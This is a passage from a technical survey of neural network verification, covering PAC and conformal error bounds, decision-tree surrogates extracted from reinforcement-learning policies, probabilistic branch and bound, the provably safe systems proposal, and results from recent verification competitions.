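DeepPAC's results barely depended on α and β. When Li and colleagues raised either value to 0.1 for 15 pairs of images and networks, the largest certified change moved by at most 1/255. They conclude that the affine models fit well. The result is evidence about typical points in the box, because the samples that determine ε are all drawn at random.

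### Where violations can hide

In the running example, the exceptions happen to be harmless. The error of g = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25 exceeds ε on a fraction 1 − 4·ε of the unit square. Allowing exceptions on 1% of the square therefore lowers the error bound only from 0.25 to 0.2475.

If a narrow spike covers 0.01% of the square, there is an 80% probability that 2,182 uniform samples all miss it. The PAC guarantee for α = 0.01 can still hold however high the spike is, because the spike covers much less than the permitted 1%.

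The permitted fraction also contains a great many inputs. If each of 784 pixels can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are about 10^748 possible images, and 1% of them is about 10^746 images. An attacker needs to find only one of these and will search for it deliberately.

The fraction also depends on the sampling distribution. With uniform samples, the error of g exceeds 0.2 on 20% of the square. If x1 and x2 stay within 0.1 of each other in practice, the error always exceeds 0.2. The certificate for uniform samples would still be correct, but it would describe inputs that the system doesn't receive.

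Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, show how much depends on the size of the bad area. They start from a finished explanation, such as LIME's linear model, and look for the largest box in which it stays faithful to the network. Their algorithm enlarges the box if it finds no violation and shrinks it otherwise. With Q uniform samples, the probability that the worst sampled value is within t of the true worst value is at least

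1 − e^(−Q·F(t))

where F(t) is the share of the region whose values are within t of the worst. In the running example, F(t) = 4·t, so 1,000 samples find an error within 0.001 of the largest with a probability of at least 98%. For a spike that covers a millionth of the region, the formula guarantees only 0.1%. Their most elaborate strategy concentrates its samples around the worst points so far, which helps if the fit gets gradually worse towards the violation. It cannot help if nothing nearby indicates the spike.

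The gaps matter particularly in control systems. The safety proof for the taxiing aircraft requires every possible path to stay within the bounds of the linear models. PAC bounds allow exceptions, which an actual path may pass through, and the controller determines which states the aircraft visits. A small α per cell therefore does not imply a small probability of leaving the runway.

### A bound on the model and a pass rate

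Li and colleagues argue that their guarantee is more valuable than a pass rate because it concerns a model of the whole region. They prove that if DeepPAC certifies a label for some α and β, the pass rate is at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − β. The reverse does not hold, because DeepPAC also requires g_j + ε to be negative at the worst corner, where random samples almost never land.

A simple calculation shows how strict this requirement is. Suppose a score difference is affine, with the same weight on all 784 pixels. Its change from the centre to the worst corner is 48 times its standard deviation over random points, because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel. If the label first fails at the corner when each pixel can change by ε, the allowed change must grow to about 21ε before 1% of random samples fail. This probably explains much of the difference between PROVERO and DeepPAC,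 because an affine model adds up many small effects that all point the same way, as an attack does.

However, the guarantee for the network itself is no stronger. The corner may be one of the exceptions, where f and g differ by more than ε. If f has a spike there that the samples missed, the label can change even though DeepPAC has certified it. The requirement on g makes the certificate harder to obtain, and in the experiments it brought the results much closer to those of proofs and attacks.

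The value of the certificate depends on the threat. If the inputs vary because of sensor noise with a known distribution, the fraction of failures is what matters, and a pass rate measures it directly. If an attacker chooses the inputs, DeepPAC's affine model is useful for finding weak points, but its certificate does not rule out a successful attack.

### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction derives an error bound ε for a fixed surrogate from m new samples. It computes the error |f(x) − g(x)| on each sample, sorts the errors and takes one of the largest as ε. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes this as scenario optimisation with a single unknown, so the number of samples needed does not depend on how many coefficients the surrogate has.

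Standard conformal prediction guarantees only that the fraction of exceptions is at most α on average over many sets of samples. A PAC guarantee also needs a confidence level for the one set actually drawn. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses 8,000 samples and discards the largest error. This gives 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of new inputs stay within the bound, but neither figure is the probability that the bound holds everywhere.

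Hashemi and colleagues study networks that assign a label to every pixel of an image. Certifying each pixel separately would add up hundreds of thousands of failure probabilities, so they bound all the outputs together. An earlier method, from *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, trained a small ReLU network as the surrogate. A verifier computed the set of the surrogate's possible outputs, and a conformal error bound widened that set to cover the original network's outputs. Only the statement about the surrogate was proved, and for larger image changes the verifier ran out of time or memory before completing that proof.

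The newer method removes the need for a verifier. It runs the network on 4,000 samples, compresses the outputs to fewer dimensions and encloses them in a convex shape. The surrogate runs the original network and, if the output falls outside the shape, moves it to the nearest point inside. This guarantees that the surrogate's outputs lie in the shape, without any analysis. However, because the surrogate g contains the network f, it is no simpler than f and does not help explain it. Nearly all the information comes from the sampled outputs and the sampled error.

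| Images | Parameters | Samples for the error bound | Share of inputs covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Road scenes | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The last row uses conformal bounds on the network's outputs directly, without a surrogate.

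Conformal prediction does not always give the tightest bound for a given number of samples. Dietrich and colleagues compared it with the holdout method, which fixes the model and its limits in advance and counts violations among fresh samples. They used both methods to check a computed set of states that an oscillating system can reach, with β = 10^−9. With 1,500 samples, the holdout method bounded the fraction of violations at 2.3% and conformal prediction at 2.8%. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%.

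The difference arises because conformal prediction requires the user to choose α before looking at the data. Dietrich and colleagues had to make the guarantee hold for every possible number of violations at once so that they could use the observed number. They generally recommend the holdout method or scenario optimisation for PAC guarantees. In the simplest case, a surrogate with a fixed ε that passes 688 fresh samples without a violation has a guarantee with α = 0.01 and β = 0.001.

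The verification competition has to score statistical answers alongside proofs. NNV's statistical method is conformal, and according to Kaulen and colleagues it scales to larger networks than the tool's other methods. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool can gain points on average with evidence well short of proof, provided its answer is more than 93.75% likely to be correct. An incorrect "holds" also goes unpenalized unless another tool finds a counterexample.

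### Certain bounds on a probability

Computing the fraction of exceptions instead of estimating it can eliminate the uncertainty β. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, do this by applying branch and bound to boxes of inputs. The total probability of the boxes that satisfy the property is a lower limit on the probability that it holds, and 1 minus the total probability of the boxes that violate it is an upper limit.

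In the running example, halving the sides of the unit square gives four boxes, and the property f ≤ 1.5 is proved on three of them. The fourth box is split into quarters in the same way. The property is proved on two of these quarters, is violated everywhere on another except along one edge, which has zero probability, and remains undecided on the last. With uniformly distributed inputs, the property therefore holds with a probability between 87.5% and 93.75%. The true value is 90.6%, and further splitting narrows the range.

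On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool that also gives guaranteed bounds. Boetius and colleagues argue that such bounds are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. Computing these bounds requires the network's weights, though, and the splitting can take as much computation as it does in an ordinary proof.

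More recent methods use samples to guide the proof. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and fits regression trees to decide where to split the region. The resulting range for the probability is still guaranteed. *BaB-prob* (2025), which handles inputs with Gaussian noise, splits on the phases of ReLUs instead. The pieces have slanted sides, and their probabilities are hard to compute exactly, so the method estimates them from random samples, and its result again holds only at a given confidence level.

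Setting β to zero would make the bound on the probability of failure certain, but it would not make α zero. The bound would still apply only to the chosen input distribution, and any α above zero allows failures that an attacker could exploit.

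## Deploying the verified surrogate in place of the network

If the surrogate g replaces the network f in the finished system, the system's outputs come from g, so statement (A), the proof about the surrogate, is sufficient without an error bound or a margin of ε. An error bound is needed to connect g with f when g appears only in the proof. In the running example, g never exceeds 1.75 on the unit square, so a system that runs g keeps its output below 1.8, although f reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1).

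How closely the surrogate matches the network still affects the system's performance, but a poor match cannot invalidate the proof. The surrogate can also no longer be local, because it must produce an output for every input the system receives.

Most research on replacing a network with a surrogate deals with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives a reward for good results. The trained network is a policy, a function that takes the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a cart, and returns an action.

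### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate such a network. The network serves as the teacher. For any state s it supplies the action it would take, along with Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward if the system takes action a now and follows the network afterwards. VIPER works as follows:

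1. Let the network control the system for several runs, and record each state with the network's action.
2. Give each recorded state a weight equal to Q for the network's action minus Q for the worst action.
3. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states in proportion to their weight, and fit a tree to it.
4. Let the tree control the system. Label each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there, and add these to the records.
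5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the best tree.

Step 4 comes from an earlier algorithm, DAGGER. A tree that makes a small mistake can steer the system into states that the network never reaches. If the records came only from the network's runs, they would contain no examples of how to recover from those states.

VIPER adds the weights in step 2 because the choice of action hardly matters in many states, while in others a single mistake forfeits all later reward. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor in which the network walks left and leaves through a door just before the end, earning a reward of T. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network in every state but one, but it misses the door and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, but it reaches another exit, where its reward falls short of T by less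 than 1. Weighting disagreements by the reward they lose therefore favours the second policy, even though the first disagrees with the network less often.

For models with a convex training loss, Bastani and colleagues bound how much less reward the imitating model earns than the network. Decision trees do not have such a loss, so the guarantee does not cover VIPER. In practice, VIPER's weighting of the training examples makes its trees much smaller than DAGGER's. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967.

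### What the VIPER proofs assume

Bastani and colleagues verified trees for Pong, for a simplified version of it, and for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

| Property | Tree | Method and time | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong: the paddle never misses the ball | 31 nodes | Z3, under 5 s | Exact and piecewise linear |
| Atari Pong: small changes to the state leave the action unchanged | 769 nodes | Linear programs, under 3 s per state | None |
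| Cart-pole: the pole stays up for 10 steps | 3 nodes suffice for full reward | Z3, 1.5 s | Linear approximation |
| Cart-pole: the system settles at rest | 3 nodes, with linear functions at the leaves | Sum-of-squares optimisation, 3.9 s | Polynomial of degree 5 |

Toy Pong has one paddle and a ball that bounces without friction. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies from the new position, so the proof covers a game of any length. The proof requires a minimum vertical speed because a slower ball could take more than 40 steps to return.

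The first proof attempt failed because Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, and the proof succeeded with either. One adds a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in this situation. The other lengthens the paddle, which changes the game rather than the policy. The original network did not fail from this position, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to tell whether it fails from others.

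In Atari Pong, the tree receives seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle, which a separate program has to extract from the screen. Linear programs find the nearest state at which the tree would act differently. This took less than three seconds for each of five random states. Reluplex, run on a network for the same task, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and produced no answer for the fifth after an hour.

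A tree that is robust in this sense can still lose the game. Bastani and colleagues could not try to prove that the tree wins, because they had no model of how the game behaves. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up over a long run.

Neither the cart-pole network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, since the reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore extracted a new tree from a classical control method that computes its actions from the equations of motion. Their stability proof is valid for this tree, but it is not an example of replacing a network. The proof covers starting states in which all four state variables are within 0.03 of rest, and it uses only the leaf that contains the resting state, where the tree is a single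 linear function.

### Checking the trees for longer

Ten steps are a small part of a cart-pole run, which lasts 200 steps or more. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extends the check by passing boxes of states through the tree and the equations of motion, one step at a time. The tree's thresholds split each box exactly into smaller boxes, and interval arithmetic bounds where each smaller box goes next.

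König and colleagues trained 21 new trees with VIPER and selected three with nearly the maximum reward. All three passed the check for ten steps, and none passed it for 200. For two of the trees, they also found actual runs that fail before step 200. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed the problem. The third tree may have failed the check only because the bounds were too loose.

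König and colleagues then used failed proofs to improve a different set of trees, trained by reinforcement learning without a network as teacher. Their program traces each violation back ten steps and starts half of the new training runs from the states there. On cart-pole, the average number of proved steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No tree reached 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, possibly because the additional training stopped each run at step 200, while the reward is measured over 500 steps.

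The method did better on a task with two state variables, in which a car must gain momentum to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, it produced a tree that provably gets the car to the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. Here the average reward rose from 84 to 92.

### Slanted boundaries

An ordinary decision tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. MoËT's mixtures of trees avoid this because their gate is linear. Vasic and colleagues illustrate this with a square grid where the best action changes along the diagonal. VIPER's tree needs 9 nodes on a 5 by 5 grid and 21 on a 10 by 10 grid. The mixture has the same size on every grid, with one linear test and one fixed action on each side.

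A mixture of this form was also enough for cart-pole, where it chose the same action as the network more than 99% of the time. A VIPER tree of depth 6, which is a less flexible type of model, agreed with the network 97% of the time despite being more complex than the mixture. Vasic and colleagues also trained mixtures for four other tasks but verified only those for cart-pole.

### Using the tree to design a controller

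The trees so far had to pass verification themselves, and any that failed had to be repaired or retrained. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) expect trees to be difficult to repair manually without losing performance. The paper uses the tree only as advice for a program that constructs a correct controller.

In one example, a taxi collects passengers on a 10 by 10 grid and must visit a petrol station at least every 30 steps. The network's training did not include this rule. The program treats the problem as a two-player game. One player picks the current situation, which determines the action that the tree recommends. The other, the controller, chooses an action and earns a point if it follows the recommendation. The program looks for a controller strategy that obeys the rule whatever the first player does and, subject to that, guarantees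 as many points as possible.

The resulting controller satisfies the rule even if the tree is a poor copy of the network, because the tree affects only the points. It collected an average of 122 passengers in 1,000 steps. The network collected 159 without visiting the petrol station. If a controller had been built from the rule alone, nothing in the rule would have made it collect passengers. Using a more accurate surrogate, a forest of five trees, did not help. The forest collected 154 passengers on its own, compared with 147 for the single tree, but the controller based on the forest collected only 96.

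Another option is to keep the network and add a shield, a verified program that overrides forbidden actions. This preserves the network's behaviour wherever it is already safe. However, when Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues added a wall that was absent during training, the shielded taxi got stuck because the network kept outputting moves into the wall. The controller designed using the tree as a guide got past the wall.

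### Teams of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted decision trees from networks that control teams of drones. The simulated drones move on a 20 by 20 grid, exchange messages and try to reach three targets without colliding. Each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes and made the same choice as the network in 97.9% of test cases. The model checker PRISM then computed the probability of various events. For five drones, this took 52 minutes and gave a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. For seven drones, it took 3 hours and 46 minutes.

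To draw conclusions about the networks from the tree, Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's collision probability can exceed the tree's by at most the number of steps times the rate at which the two models disagree. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, that limit is 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. With this bound, proving that the network's collision probability is below 1% would require the two models to agree on about 99.9965% of decisions. Simulations of the networks gave a collision probability of 0.2%, which suggests but does not prove that the true value is below 1%.

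Controlling the drones with the trees instead of the networks would make this link unnecessary. The 0.3% would still not be a proven limit, because PRISM analyses the drones in pairs and uses simulations to estimate how the others behave. Farooq and Iqbal state that they do not claim provably conservative bounds.

### How much performance replacement costs

The table compares networks with the surrogates that could replace them. The half-cheetah is a simulated running robot from the VIPER experiments, and the lunar lander is one of the tasks from the MoËT experiments.

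| Task | Measure | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Reward | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | Score | 21 | 21 |
| Lunar lander | Reward | 191 | about 215 (tree), over 260 (mixture) |
| Half-cheetah | Reward | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Taxi | Passengers | 159 | 147 (tree), 158 (100 boosted trees) |
| Five drones | Runs reaching all targets | 48.2% | 43.8% |

The losses are at most about 9%, and on the lunar lander the surrogates did better than their teacher. That comparison is biased in their favor because Vasic and colleagues picked the best of many trained models. The 43.8% for the drones is an estimate from PRISM rather than a result from test runs.

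These figures do not fully measure what a proof requires. Nobody verified the 9,757-node half-cheetah tree or the lunar lander surrogates. For the taxi, the drop from 147 to 122 passengers came from adding the petrol station rule. The drone trees are the largest here that were formally analysed, and their analysis did not produce a strict proof.

### Extracting programs from much larger networks

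Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose replacement for AI systems far more powerful than these controllers. They want such systems to run only as proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a formal proof that they meet a specification. They divide the work into four tasks:

- Discover the algorithms and knowledge, which neural networks already do well.
- Write the specification, which humans should do with help from AI.
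- Write a program that meets the specification.
- Prove that it does.

AI would take over the last two tasks. A language model could write the program directly, or another AI could examine the trained network's weights and reconstruct the algorithm inside it. The second approach would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. VIPER, in contrast, uses only the network's behavior.

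The AI that writes the program and the proof need not be trustworthy, because a separate program checks the proof. This checker can be very small, such as the one for the mathematical language MetaMath, which has about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro also want secure hardware that runs only programs that have a valid proof.

The drone trees and the work of König and colleagues came after this proposal, but neither tests its central step. The drone trees imitate a network's decisions rather than reconstructing its algorithm, and König and colleagues improved trees that were not learned from a network. Both used small simulated tasks, so they provide little evidence about extraction from a large language model.

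### Would the program perform as well?

The first objection to the proposal is that a program simple enough to verify may be much less capable than the network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no such loss. They argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and that once training has produced a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently.

The small losses in the table are consistent with this view, but those tasks have few variables and simple actions. Vasic and colleagues accept limited expressiveness in exchange for easier verification. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that networks tend to generalise better than trees, and that a tree which always matched the network would probably be huge. A general program could be more compact than a tree. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a program with enough structure for a proof can capture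 what a large network has learned. If the network has learned largely millions of loosely related patterns, the program may be as hard to analyse as the network.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe the inner workings of language models as too messy to verify easily, so they want to extract a program first. They concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, and that this ability could come too late to make such an AI safe. They therefore propose giving the conversion to a separate AI with full access to the network's weights.

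### Who writes the specification?

A proof is only as useful as the condition it proves, and nobody knows how to express "do no harm" as a formula. Even for cart-pole, a policy that earned full reward was not necessarily stable, and Bastani and colleagues discovered this only because they checked stability separately.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many valuable conditions are much easier to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They suggest starting with such problems and with dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesis machines, which could refuse any job that lacks a safety proof. This would make the approach useful before anyone can formalise human values, but someone would still have to define which DNA sequences are safe.

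The proof also needs a model of the world in which the program acts. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes. He also doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a realistic general AI will keep its original goals. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) list the missing model as a research problem. They want to treat physical devices as approximate computations and bound the error. Deploying the surrogate removes the need to bound its distance from the network, but their plan would require a similar bound between the model and the physical world.

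They also argue that there is no safe alternative to proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. For a computer with finitely many states and a precise specification, a true safety property has a proof in principle, but that proof could be too long for anyone to find or check. The lack of a known proof therefore does not show that a system is unsafe.

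## What verification costs and what limits its scale

Verifying a network f through a surrogate g requires computation for three tasks: building g, proving a property of g, and proving that g stays within ε of f. A simpler g reduces the computation for the first two tasks but does little for the third, because the error proof has to analyse f however simple g is.

| Method | Building g | Property of g | Error against f | What sets the limit |
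|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to samples | Network runs and a regression | Check one corner | Verifier query on f | Network |
| Linear bound propagation | One analysis of f | Check one corner | Same analysis | Network |
| Layer-by-layer polynomials (POLAR-Express) | One analysis of f | Bound a polynomial | Same analysis | Network |
| Polynomials on a grid (ReachNN) | Network runs on a grid | Compare coefficients | Runs on a finer grid | Number of inputs |
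| Reduced network | Intervals passed through f | Solver query on g | Same intervals | Surrogate |
| Affine model with a PAC guarantee | Samples and a linear program | Check one corner | More samples, no proof | Number of coefficients |
| Decision tree that replaces f | Training | Solver query on g | None | Surrogate |

The gap between the time needed to analyse a surrogate and the time needed to prove its error bound is largest for fitted linear models. In LinearizeNN, finding the extremes of a linear model takes a few multiplications, while the competition allowed an average of 15 minutes for each error proof. For reduced networks, analysing the surrogate takes longer than bounding its error, because passing intervals through the original network f is quick and the solver then has to work on the reduced network g. If the solver keeps returning spurious counterexamples, g grows back towards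 the size of f.

### When to verify the network directly

A fidelity query is rarely easier than a query about f alone, because it contains every ReLU of f as well as anything that g adds. Proving |f − g| ≤ ε also requires tight bounds everywhere in the region, whereas proving f ≤ c requires them only where f comes close to c.

In the running example, linear bounds with CROWN's default slope for the second ReLU give f ≤ 2·x2, which immediately proves f ≤ 2.1 on the unit square. But subtracting g = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25 from the same bound gives f − g ≤ 0.25 + 0.5·(x2 − x1), which reaches 0.75 at (0, 1), so the verifier would have to adjust the slope or split the problem to prove the true error bound of 0.25.

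For a tree with constant leaves, the fidelity query consists entirely of direct queries, because the error on a leaf's box is at most ε exactly when f stays within ε of the leaf's value there. A tree with k leaves therefore requires k proofs about the range of f, and those proofs are already enough for anyone who only wanted that range.

A surrogate can still save time if it is used to verify many properties. Suppose the fidelity query takes time F, and each property takes time D to verify on the network and S on the surrogate. For n properties, the surrogate is faster if F + n·S < n·D, or n > F/(D − S). With F = 10 minutes, D = 2 minutes and S = 1 second, it saves time from the sixth property onwards, provided that every property holds with enough margin for ε. A surrogate is also useful when the next tool in the chain cannot take networks as input, as with the taxiing aircraft, or when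 the surrogate itself will run in the finished system.

### One tree is easy, many trees are not

Checking a single decision tree takes time roughly proportional to its size, since a program only has to look at each leaf once.

This fails for the sum of several trees, because the highest leaf of one tree may exclude the highest leaf of another. Finding a compatible combination is NP-complete, which can be proved by reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". No known algorithm solves it quickly for every list of clauses.

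Finding the largest output of a tree ensemble is at least as hard as 3-SAT, because any 3-SAT formula can be turned into an ensemble. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with values above 0.5 read as true, and each clause becomes a tree. The tree for "a or not b or c" tests the three inputs in turn and outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of the trees reaches the number of clauses only if one input satisfies all of them. These trees have depth three, so the problem remains hard even when depth is limited to three. Since a proposed counterexample is easy to check, deciding whether an ensemble's output can reach a given value is NP-complete.

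For ReLU networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, trace the corresponding result to the paper that introduced Reluplex, which also starts from 3-SAT. One way to build the network uses two kinds of neuron:

- For each clause, ReLU(1 − t1 − t2 − t3), where each t is x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. With inputs of 0 and 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
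- For each variable, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x. It is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so it rules out values in between.

The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes both sums zero. One hidden layer is enough.

Ladner and colleagues include 100 queries of this kind in the 2026 verification competition, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution, and four tools answered all 100 queries correctly. Because the problem is NP-complete, some queries of a given size are probably very hard. NP-completeness doesn't determine which ones, but random formulas of this size are not among them.

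### Inputs, region width and unstable neurons

The running time of methods that divide the input region depends mainly on the number of inputs. With eight cells per axis, a region with n inputs has 8^n cells. Assuming each cell takes a thousandth of a second, checking every cell for ten inputs would take about 12 days.

| Inputs | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 4,096 | 4 s |
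| 6 | 262,144 | 4.4 min |
| 8 | 16.8 million | 4.7 hours |
| 10 | 1.07 billion | 12.4 days |

Branch and bound usually needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid, but in the worst case the number of boxes grows in the same way as the grid's. The number of coefficients in a polynomial built on a grid also grows this way.

When a verifier splits on ReLUs, its worst case depends on the number of unstable neurons rather than the number of inputs. A neuron is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the region.

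The number of unstable neurons depends on the width of the region. If a first-layer neuron has weighted sum z0 at the centre of the box, and each input can vary by up to r in either direction, the sum ranges over z0 ± r·Σ|w_i|, where the w_i are the neuron's weights. The neuron is therefore unstable only if |z0| < r·Σ|w_i|. If the values of z0 are spread evenly around zero, halving r halves both the number of unstable neurons and the average error that each remaining one contributes to a linear surrogate. In a network with one hidden layer, ε therefore falls by a factor of about four.

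More regions are needed to cover the same inputs when each region is narrower. A box with n unstable neurons has up to 2^n cases. If the network has d inputs, halving every side of the box produces 2^d smaller boxes with about n/2 unstable neurons each, or up to about 2^(d + n/2) cases in total. This lowers the worst case if n is more than 2d. For 4 inputs and 40 unstable neurons, it drops from about a trillion cases to 17 million. For an image with 3,072 inputs, halving every side would produce 2^3,072 boxes, which is too many to check, so verifiers for image networks split on ReLUs instead.

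Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons are unstable. In the running example, the first ReLU is always active and passes on x1 + x2. The expression

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 1

has the same value, but both of its ReLUs can switch on the unit square. With parallel linear bounds, the error bound of the surrogate rises from 0.25 to 0.75, although neither f nor g has changed. In the 2026 competition, two tools solved all 120 queries in a set made with ReluSplitter. SuperSimple, which computes bounds without splitting, solved 52.

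### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also influence the number of unstable neurons during training by adding a penalty that depends on computed output bounds. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and, as Ladner and colleagues report, ran α-β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The "wide" networks have more neurons per layer.

| Images and change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with proof | Timeouts |
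|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger region time out less often than those trained for the smaller one. Training for a larger region probably leaves fewer neurons unstable, but it lowers accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Networks that keep more of their accuracy are harder to verify. For the wide network at 2/255, the proved accuracy of 60.3% could be up to 14.3 points too low, because the property might hold in every case that timed out.

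Training of this kind also helps only someone who is free to replace f before deployment.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual competition gives the broadest view of what verifiers can handle. Kaulen and colleagues describe 25 sets of queries in 2025, 16 in the main part, with seven tools in the final ranking. The 2026 competition had 30 sets, 24 in the main part, and 13 tools. In both years the rules capped the time limits at six hours per set, though two sets exceeded this in 2026. Each team chose among cloud machines of equal cost, such as one with 32 virtual processors and one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

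α-β-CROWN won both times. In 2026, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on ten of the 24 sets, from Ladner and colleagues.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 600 s | 32 of 32 |
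| Database and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 110 s | 194 of 194 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
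| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The tiny sentence classifiers account for nearly a third of the queries and raise the overall rate from 91% to 94%. Of the 209 queries that α-β-CROWN left unsolved, 190 come from five sets about image classifiers: 77 about the vision transformers, 40 about CIFAR-100, 28 about the small classifiers, 23 about TinyImageNet and 22 from a set of 60 about Kaulen's six networks. Kaulen deliberately made the last set hard by including 18 queries that had already timed out at 1,000 seconds. For the traffic sign networks, all 36 answers are counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

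SuperSimple, which uses only an attack and one round of linear bounds, solved 1,551 (46%) of the queries in the main part on a machine without a graphics card.

Verification tools have improved considerably on the collision avoidance networks. When researchers first posed the 186 queries about these networks, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the 116-second limit, many in about two seconds.

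### Why parameters do not measure difficulty

In the table, every query on a network with 138 million parameters is solved, while more than a third of the queries on transformers less than a thousandth of its size remain unsolved. The two sets differ in several ways.

The first is how the proposers chose the queries. The large classifier has only 18 queries, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A proof for one changed pixel has to cover only a tiny region. For the transformers, every input value can change by 1/255. Their proposers also removed each query that a simple bounding method could prove or an attack could refute, so only harder ones remain. They applied a similar filter to CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

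A network's architecture also affects how hard it is to verify. The large classifier consists of convolutions, which are affine functions, ReLUs, and operations that pick the largest of several values. Once a verifier has fixed which case applies at each ReLU and each maximum, the network is affine and the bounds are exact. A transformer multiplies values that all depend on the input and passes the results through a softmax, which contains exponentials. Splitting narrows the ranges of these values but never makes the product of two varying numbers affine. The proposers therefore had to shrink the transformers to two or three layers, with an accuracy of about 60%, so that verifiers had a chance of succeeding.

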